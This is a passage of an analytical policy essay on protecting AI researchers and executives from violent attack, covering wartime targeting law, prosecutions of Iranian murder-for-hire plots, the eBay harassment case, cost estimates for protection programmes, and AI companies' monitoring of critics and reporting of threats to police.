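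Zwanenburg concluded that the attacks seemed to violate the law. He cites the record of a 2006 expert meeting, at which several participants insisted that even nuclear weapons experts kept their protection, however valuable they were. He also doubts that any single scientist today contributes as much as Robert Oppenheimer did. For those who accept an exception for people of decisive value, that last argument would make replaceability legally relevant.

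For AI, the narrower view is safer. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a legal researcher at Newcastle University, warns that governments could apply a test of criticality in their own interest, calling almost any expert at an important technology company indispensable to the enemy. Schmitt's test also requires facts about a person's role that outsiders often lack, as the conflicting accounts of Shamghadri's work showed.

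*From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha et al., 2025) says that an attacker must presume a person is a protected civilian when the facts are in doubt. The American military added a similar presumption to its Law of War Manual in July 2023 (*Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Articles of War, 2023). When the doubt is about what direct participation means, Schmitt would favor counting the conduct as participation, because a broad interpretation gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. AI researchers may find it hard to stay away when the army can buy the same model as everyone else.

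### An officer, a contractor and a researcher

An army officer who maintains her country's AI systems is a combatant. In wartime, the enemy may attack her even if she has never touched a weapon, because the army could give her a combat role at any time. The law still limits how the enemy may kill her. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing "treacherously", and a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I, treats pretending to be a civilian as a form of treachery. Parks thought the law on civilian disguise was unsettled, and noted that Britain had decorated an officer who entered a German headquarters in civilian clothes and killed the commanding general.

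The US Army has also long read the Hague Regulations as a ban on putting a price on an enemy's head. If a state was behind the website that offered $100,000 for killing Israeli academics, the offer would have been unlawful in wartime even if every person on the list had been a soldier.

A contractor who builds targeting software is harder to classify. When she designs it in her company's office, she is much like the ammunition worker. If she joins a military unit and helps it use the software to pick targets, she is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, because the ICRC lists identifying targets and sending tactical intelligence to attacking forces as examples of this.

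Keskin Kalyon applies this distinction to Palantir, whose engineers often work closely with clients to set up and run its systems. She argues that an engineer who helps operate those systems in the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part, even without knowing which strikes will follow. Palantir says that people still choose and approve the targets. Keskin Kalyon considers most of its employees protected, including those who build its general AI infrastructure. On her analysis, Iran could not lawfully treat the staff of all 18 companies on its March 2026 list as targets.

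The comparison with a factory is less exact for software. A shell may take months to reach the front, but an engineer can correct a targeting program from home and soldiers can use the new version within minutes. The American approach gives some weight to closeness in time and place, and this engineer is close to the fighting in time but far from it in place. A sensible boundary would separate general improvements to the program from help with a particular list of targets.

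The contractor's protection after work depends on which interpretation of the law the attacker follows. Under the ICRC's guidance, she regains it when her specific act ends. The United States rejects this "revolving door" for people who take part repeatedly, so under its approach an engineer who helps plan strikes every week could be a lawful target on her day off. The same approach could make lawful targets of the many such engineers at American companies.

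A researcher on a general model keeps a civilian's protection even if an army uses the model, as has already happened. According to Keskin Kalyon, Palantir's chief executive confirmed that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Palantir's systems during the Iran war. If a researcher makes such a model better at reading long documents, which helps hospitals and law firms as well as military analysts, she has at most added to the army's capacity, and she did not design the improvement to harm its enemy. Schmitt agrees that research does not count as direct participation in hostilities merely because it turns out to be useful for a weapon. Her legal position would change if her company sent her to help a unit use the model in combat operations.

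She may still be in danger at work, because a data centre that an army relies on can become a lawful target. The attacker then only has to take feasible precautions and ensure that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Rodenhäuser and colleagues advise companies to separate military from civilian computing where they can, and to learn how their services may endanger their staff. They also recommend that states enlist civilians who will work close to the fighting, or at least warn them of the risks. Enlistment would make their status clear, but it would also make it lawful for the enemy to attack them at any time.

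Deliberately killing a protected civilian is a war crime, but the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court. The first three can also veto Security Council action. National courts are more likely to punish the killers, provided the police can arrest them.

### Prosecuting state-backed plots

In August 2022 American prosecutors charged Shahram Poursafi, whom they described as a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, over an alleged plot to murder John Bolton, a former national security adviser. They said the plot was probably revenge for the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Poursafi allegedly offered $300,000 to an FBI informant. He faces up to 10 years in prison for attempted murder-for-hire and up to 15 for supporting a murder plot across borders, but he has never stood trial. The United States later offered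 up to $20 million for information about him.

The plots against Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist in New York, are a better test of whether prosecution deters, because they continued after the first charges. In July 2021 prosecutors charged an Iranian intelligence official and three others with conspiring to kidnap her. A year later police stopped a man near her home and found a loaded rifle in his car. In January 2023 prosecutors charged him and two alleged leaders of an Eastern European criminal group, Rafat Amirov and Polad Omarov, with plotting to kill her for $500,000. The gunman pleaded guilty and testified against the other two. A jury convicted both in March 2025, and a judge sentenced each to 25 years that October.

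While Amirov and Omarov were awaiting trial, prosecutors announced another alleged plot against Alinejad. In November 2024 they accused a man in Iran of promising two New Yorkers $100,000 to kill her, and one of the New Yorkers later pleaded guilty.

If prosecutors are right about who was behind the plots, the charges of 2021 and 2023 evidently did not persuade Iran to leave Masih Alinejad alone. Such operations had also continued after 2013, when an American judge sentenced Manssor Arbabsiar to 25 years for his part in an Iranian plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington. Iran may have dropped other plans for fear of exposure, and the sentences of October 2025 are too recent to judge. But these known plots failed because informants or police stopped them, which is better evidence for denial than for punishment.

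American courts have imprisoned hired agents rather than sponsors because the agents have to come within reach of the police to do the work, while the sponsor can stay in Tehran. Iran does not extradite its officials to the United States, and an American federal court cannot begin a trial without the defendant. In October 2024 prosecutors charged a Revolutionary Guards general over the rifle plot, but they had no way to bring him to court.

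Punishing agents still makes attacks somewhat more expensive, because a rational agent wants payment for the risk. Suppose a gunman would give up $2 million to avoid a long prison sentence and puts his chance of arrest at 0.05. He will ask for at least 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000. If a sentence twice as long seems twice as bad to him, his price rises to $200,000. If he instead faces the original sentence but thinks his chance of arrest is 0.5, his price rises to $1 million. Frequent arrests therefore matter more than very long sentences, but for a state, even $1 million would add little to K, the cost of mounting the attack.

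The greater risk to the sponsor comes from the people it tries to hire, because it has to approach strangers and some of them may be informants, as in the Bolton case. If each approach has a 0.3 chance of reaching an informant, a sponsor that needs three recruits has only a 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 chance of avoiding informants altogether. An informant can ruin the plot as well as identify the sponsor, so police use of informants lowers s, the chance of success, and raises a, the chance of attribution.

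States sometimes use prisoner exchanges to recover agents they value. In 2021 a Belgian court sentenced Assadollah Assadi, an Iranian diplomat based in Vienna, to 20 years for a plot to bomb an opposition rally near Paris. Police had arrested him in Germany, where his diplomatic immunity did not protect him. Iran imprisoned a Belgian aid worker and exchanged him for Assadi in 2023. In a similar exchange in 2024, Russia recovered the man who carried out the 2019 Berlin killing. Both agents had spent just under five years in custody. An intelligence officer who expects such an exchange has much less to fear from a 20-year or life sentence, and the exchanges also give governments a reason to seize innocent foreigners.

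Sanctions let a government freeze an official's assets and forbid business with him even when it cannot arrest him or convince a jury. The US Treasury sanctioned Poursafi in 2023, and in January 2024 the United States and Britain sanctioned Iranian intelligence officials and criminals together. Naming both groups in one announcement makes it harder for a state to disown the criminals it hires.

But an official who never leaves Iran and keeps no money abroad may hardly notice such sanctions. The threat of new sanctions could deter China far more than it deters Iran, because China trades so widely. But those sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them.

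Governments can also expel intelligence officers who work under diplomatic cover, as they did after the Salisbury poisoning. The Netherlands expelled two Iranian embassy employees in 2018 after the killings of two Dutch citizens of Iranian origin. The United States has less use for this measure against Iran, which has had no embassy in Washington since 1980. Expulsions are also less effective against an intelligence service whose officers stay abroad and recruit strangers from there.

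### When the offender is a company

A company that arranged an attack would usually be easier to punish than a state, because courts can reach its managers and bank accounts. No AI company is known to have arranged an attack. A case involving the online marketplace eBay is a useful analogy for how the law would treat a company that did, although the case did not involve AI and the victims were not physically injured.

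In 2019 eBay staff harassed a Massachusetts couple who published a newsletter for online sellers and had sometimes criticised the company. Members of its security team sent the couple anonymous threats and disturbing parcels, some containing live insects, and travelled across the country to watch them. They concealed eBay's involvement and later tried to obstruct the police investigation. Seven former employees and contractors pleaded guilty. The former senior director of safety and security received 57 months in prison, and another former director two years.

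Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors need not show that its board approved. In January 2024, federal prosecutors charged eBay with four counts of stalking, one of witness tampering and one of obstructing justice. The company admitted the facts and agreed to pay a $3 million fine, the maximum of $500,000 for each of the six counts. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if eBay kept to the terms, which included accepting an outside monitor.

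eBay's revenue in 2023 was about $10 billion, so the company earned the amount of the fine in less than three hours. Such a sum would not deter a large AI company that expected to gain months on a competitor. American courts can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime, but prosecutors would first have to prove how much a delay to the competitor was worth. The company might also lose government contracts and many of its own researchers, who could reasonably wonder what it would do to them if they left.

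The threat of prison gives managers a more personal reason to refuse, because a company can pay their legal bills but cannot go to prison in their place. However, prosecutors must prove that each manager knowingly took part. eBay's chief executive at the time sent an angry message about taking down the newsletter's editor, but he denied knowing about the harassment, and prosecutors did not charge him. An executive who tells subordinates to solve a problem and asks no questions may therefore escape punishment, much as a minister can by keeping deniability.

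The case also suggests that companies should look for this danger in their own security teams, since the people who ran the harassment worked in the department that was supposed to keep eBay's staff safe. Security teams at AI companies therefore need lawyers or other outsiders who can see how they use the information they collect about people, and stop them if necessary.

A foreign company may be almost as hard to punish as a foreign state, particularly if its government owns it or refuses to cooperate. American prosecutors could still seize its property in the United States and have its managers arrested if they travelled to countries willing to extradite them. A company that sells its models worldwide would have much to lose, but one that operates only at home would have little reason to fear prosecution.

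## Proposals and measures to protect AI experts

Courts seldom reach the people who order covert attacks, which is a good reason to do more to protect potential victims. In 2025, Frazier proposed that the American government do more to protect AI experts. Companies have been buying protection, mostly for their chief executives.

### Frazier's three options

Frazier compares how talent and the other inputs to AI are protected. Export controls limit where advanced chips can go, and companies guard their data with strong cybersecurity. Trade secret and employment law punish staff who give away algorithms, and the government prioritises defending power plants. Frazier finds no clear strategy for protecting the experts.

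The comparison is a little unfair, because most of these measures prevent theft rather than destruction. An export rule would not stop anyone from blowing up a chip, and murdering an engineer is already a serious crime. But Frazier's basic point still holds, because local police mostly deal with local criminals, and a foreign intelligence service is a much harder opponent.

Frazier's most ambitious option is a programme modelled on witness protection. The US Marshals Service guards government witnesses and their dependants, usually gives them new identities and often relocates them. Frazier accepts that AI experts are unlikely to change their names and that many would refuse to move. The government could still help a researcher who works remotely from a rural area move to a city with more police. Moving everyone to the same city would save money but make them easier to find. Participation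 would have to be voluntary because the Constitution limits government interference with freedom of movement.

Witness protection protects people mainly by hiding them. An AI researcher who publishes papers and speaks at conferences cannot hide without giving up much of the job, and the programme would lose most of its effectiveness if participants stayed in public view. Its protection of dependants is more useful, since an attacker can threaten a researcher through a spouse or child.

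The government could instead subsidise the protection that companies give their staff. Frazier thinks this would raise far fewer civil-liberties concerns, and that companies might compete for experts by offering better security. However, the richest companies would probably spend the money on guards they would have hired anyway. Frazier is most worried about less famous experts and those at poorer start-ups, so a subsidy for small companies would serve his purpose better.

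The most modest option is a channel for sharing information with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would report worrying messages, suspicious activity and senior staff's planned trips abroad. The State Department has run a similar exchange for American organisations overseas since 1985. A 2015 directive also requires American intelligence agencies, with some exceptions, to warn intended victims when they learn of an impending attempt to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. That duty already covers AI researchers, but it helps only if an agency discovers the plot.

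### What a programme would cost

Frazier estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 a year per person after adjusting for inflation. He gives no breakdown and acknowledges that protecting people who refuse to stay anonymous would cost more.

They would cost far more, because $80,000 does not pay for constant guarding. Keeping one guard on duty for all 8,760 hours of a year would take about $193,000 in wages alone, even at $22 an hour, the pay that a San Francisco guards' union leader complained about in The American Prospect. The Marshals Service avoids this expense by providing round-the-clock protection only in high-threat settings, such as a trial. At other times, a witness depends mostly on secrecy.

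Protection against a hostile state can cost even more. In 2022 the State Department told Congress it was spending more than $2 million a month to guard two former officials whom Iran had threatened. That is about $12 million per person per year, or 150 times Frazier's figure.

The table shows what a programme would cost at four rates. The estimates are based on the same protection for everyone and exclude relatives and administration. The $60 hourly rate is invented and covers a trained guard's pay and the employer's other expenses. The Nvidia figure is what the chip maker spent on its chief executive's security in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

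| Assumed rate | Per person per year | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's witness-protection estimate | $80,000 | $16 million | $80 million |
| One guard at all hours, at $60 an hour | $525,600 | $105 million | $526 million |
| Nvidia's chief executive | $3.5 million | $700 million | $3.5 billion |
| Former officials under threat from Iran | $12 million | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |

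Frazier argues that the benefits probably exceed the costs because the market values these experts at more than $100 million each. Suppose that losing an expert would cost the country exactly that much. A guard at all hours would then pay only if it lowered the yearly chance of losing the expert by

525,600 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.0053

or about one in 190. At Frazier's rate, the necessary reduction is one in 1,250. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and no state is known to have covertly killed any of them, so the typical researcher's risk is almost certainly too low to justify a permanent guard. This calculation ignores grief, fear among colleagues and the danger of war, all of which would support spending more. But cheap measures for many people, with close protection for the few who face a specific threat, would still be a much better use of the money than guarding 1,000 people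 equally.

### What companies disclose

Publicly traded American companies have to report what they spend on personal security for their top executives. A *Financial Times* analysis cited by Fortune found that ten large technology companies spent more than $45 million on their chief executives' security in 2024. Meta spent more than $27 million of that, and the other nine averaged about $2 million each. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $8.27 million, up nearly 22 per cent in a year, according to a filing quoted by Newsio.

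Executive security is common outside technology too. A study by the data firm Equilar, cited by Sherwood News, found that more than a third of the large American companies in the S&P 500 provided it. Some of the steepest percentage increases in spending started from a low base. Yu (2026), in *Early Look*, reports that HP's spending rose by almost 3,500 per cent in 2025, from $2,662 to $95,351.

These figures cover years before the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, so they can't show how companies responded to it. Sherwood News attributes much of the recent growth to the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held in 2024 and 2025 and did not have to publish such figures. The evidence for the period after April is weaker. For example, in Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, a security company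 manager said that demand from AI and technology companies had clearly risen. His company sells protection, but it would be surprising if he were wrong.

The filings also contain almost no information about the protection of ordinary researchers, which companies do not have to itemise. According to Frazier, AI companies already use badges, background checks and campus security. Some have also hired former intelligence officers. In September 2026 the Prospect reported that the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's campuses had authorised a strike over pay, and that Anthropic had advised employees to work from home.

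### What governments have done

American police and federal agents already work together after an attack. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) shows the head of the FBI's San Francisco office, the city's police chief and its district attorney at a joint news conference three days after the firebombing. That cooperation is useful, but Frazier wants agencies and companies to exchange warnings before an attack.

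Official plans have paid more attention to AI systems and secrets than to AI experts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre for companies and agencies to share information about AI security threats, mainly cyber threats. The Prospect reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Its argument concerns the "incapacity or destruction" of "systems and assets". The designation might give companies better access to intelligence, but it would not by itself provide bodyguards.

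Europe offers some partial models. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises technology companies and universities on protecting their people and ideas. The European Union's 2024 recommendation on research security deals mainly with foreign interference and unwanted transfers of knowledge. Germany went further in one case in 2024, when it gave close protection to the head of a large arms company after the United States warned of an alleged Russian plot. A government can therefore protect a private citizen without a permanent programme, provided it learns of the threat in time.

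In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that US officials might detain one as a bargaining chip. The instruction therefore appears to have been meant to control these experts as well as protect them.

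### How protection deters, and how it fails

Protection deters attacks by making them less likely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. In the earlier example, when the attacker hid well, an attack was worth 50 − 5 − 20 = +25. If better security cuts s, the chance of success, from 0.5 to 0.2, the value falls to 20 − 5 − 20 = −5, and a calculating attacker would not attack.

But the attacker may turn to someone else. Suppose an unguarded colleague is worth 60 to the attacker instead of 100. Attacking the colleague is then worth 30 − 5 − 20 = +5, so the company has moved the danger to a less famous person. In this example, an attack is no longer worthwhile once s falls below 25 ÷ B, which is 0.25 for the expert and about 0.42 for the colleague. The company reduced the expert's risk more than it needed to, and could have deterred both attacks by putting some of that effort into protecting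 the colleague. Relatives and assistants need some protection for the same reason.

Visible guards can also reveal which employees are most important. Suppose two of a team's 20 engineers are crucial, but outsiders can't tell which. An attacker who picks an engineer at random and succeeds half the time has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of harming a crucial one. If the company guards only those two, the attacker's chance of success may fall to 0.1, but the attacker now knows whom to choose, so the chance of harm to a crucial engineer doubles to 0.1. If the company guards ten engineers, including those two, and the attacker picks one of the ten at random, that chance falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

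Chief executives have less to lose from visible protection because they are already well known, but it can influence other executives. A technology founder, who would speak only anonymously for fear of attracting attention, told The Information that seeing more guards around other leaders at industry events had made him wonder whether he needed more himself. If executives judge the danger by each other's guards, security spending could keep rising even if the danger does not.

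A government programme's records would pose a similar problem, because a list of the experts whom the United States considers hardest to replace would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The theft of federal personnel records disclosed in 2015 is a reason to doubt that the government could keep such a list secret. It would be safer for companies to hold most of the details and tell federal agencies about particular people only when there is a specific threat.

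### Making a project less dependent on one person

Guards lower s, and succession planning lowers B, the benefit of a successful attack. Because the rule multiplies s by B, lowering one can substitute for lowering the other. Cutting B from 100 to 40, as in the earlier replaceability example, has the same effect as cutting s from 0.5 to 0.2.

A company can reduce its dependence on any one engineer by having colleagues share responsibility for each important system, write down the reasons for their decisions and train deputies who regularly take charge. Deputies cannot learn tacit knowledge from written records, and one who has led a project through a failure has usually learned more than one who has only read about it.

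Such preparation is useful even if nobody ever attacks. Suppose it slows a project by two weeks a year but cuts the delay after each departure from four weeks to one. With one departure a year, the company saves three weeks, for a net gain of one week. AI companies often lose staff to competitors, so resignations alone could justify the effort. A permanent guard, by contrast, is of little use to the company if no one threatens the employee.

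Sharing knowledge of a secret method also gives spies more people they could recruit, so a company that wants to prevent theft may prefer to tell as few people as possible. Some experts may be reluctant to train a replacement because it weakens their position when they negotiate their pay.

Leadership can be harder to replace than knowledge. Frazier cites OpenAI's quick reinstatement of its chief executive after the board dismissed him in 2023, when employees made clear that they considered him uniquely able to lead the company. That dependence rested largely on loyalty, which documentation cannot transfer to a successor. But a board can name an interim leader in advance and give several executives real authority, so that the company can still make decisions if it suddenly loses its leader.

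This resilience can deter attacks only if people outside the company know about it. A company should therefore keep the details of its guards quiet but say openly that it has capable deputies. Public filings can give the opposite impression. According to Fortune, Meta justified its security spending by citing "the importance" of its chief executive to the company and called his position unique. Shareholders may need that explanation, but anyone who reads it can see that the company believes it depends heavily on one man.

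### The risk of state control

Frazier recognises that a researcher's own government may be more dangerous than a foreign one. His example is Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study crops. By 1929 the Soviet government was keeping a record of his activities because it suspected him of conspiring with its domestic opponents. Officials seized him while he was on an expedition in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

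The United States today is very different from Stalin's Soviet Union, but some of the information needed to protect people would also help to control them. An agency that knows about an expert's foreign trips and contacts could use that knowledge to question the expert's loyalty. Frazier, for example, suggests that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring about 50 of its researchers who had spent time at American institutions and impeding their return to China, though he says he does not endorse this. A government that took up the idea would be treating visiting scientists as assets to keep.

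Voluntary protection can also become hard to refuse. The health company CVS requires its chief executive to accept personal security, according to Sherwood News, and an AI company could impose similar terms on senior researchers. Such a requirement may be reasonable for a well-paid executive, but it would be much more intrusive for an engineer whose guards reported to an employer worried about leaks. The guards would learn about friendships, medical appointments and perhaps job interviews with competitors. A company should therefore prohibit its security staff from passing this information to managers unless it concerns a threat.

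People who depend on government protection also risk losing it for political reasons. In January 2025 President Trump ended Secret Service protection for John Bolton, by then a prominent critic, despite the alleged Iranian plot to kill him. That precedent might make an AI researcher in a federal programme hesitate to criticise the government. Written criteria and a right of appeal would help. Frazier also suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, but Trump removed three of its members that month, which left it without a quorum.

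### Monitoring a company's critics

Security work at AI companies can affect the freedom of people outside the company. On 9 September 2026 the Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The Prospect's evidence included a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, which listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states. Anthropic security staff had also said in a podcast that they learned from an outside monitoring service that a protest would start early, which let them keep an executive away from it.

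The Prospect called this a "pre-crime" approach, and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeated the term. The Anthropic staff quoted by the Prospect spoke of "predictive and preventative" work, ordinary language in corporate security. Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply is its July statement to The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early.

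Avoiding a protest does the protesters little harm, and neither article shows that Anthropic searched users' conversations to find its critics. The job advertisement is more worrying because it groups protest, which is lawful, with terrorism. A company that does this may start to keep records on people who have threatened no one.

Reporting explicit threats is easier to defend. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine reports from Anthropic to the city's police in 2026, based on police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. Five of the reports were about messages to Claude or customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave police identifying details, such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its staff doubted the threat.

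In July, a user told Claude that they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with emergency and suicide helpline numbers, and Anthropic went to the police the next day. An analyst told officers he did not find the threat credible, partly because no attack had occurred. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund told customer support he would come to the office with a pistol. An Anthropic security employee found that the man had a history of violent crime and considered the threat credible. The man later said the company "did what it was supposed to do".

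Another man told Claude in August that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest or charge him. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told police that the man was going to kill everyone at the company but did not give them transcripts. The Prospect says the company cited internal policy. Withholding transcripts protects some of a user's privacy, but once the company has given police a name, it also keeps them from judging whether the words were a threat or a joke. Anthropic may not have withheld messages consistently, because the police report on the July case quotes the user's message.

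Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and someone then carried out a threat. He also warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to "over-disclose". A company faces serious consequences for missing a real attacker and almost none for sending police to a harmless user's door, so it will tend to report too much even if everyone acts in good faith.

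Anthropic could reduce that harm by giving police the threatening passage and the user's name, stating its own doubts, and withholding the rest of the conversation unless a court orders its release. It could also delete information about peaceful protesters once an event is over, and let an outside reviewer check whether its list of "persons of interest" includes anyone who has done nothing more than oppose the company.
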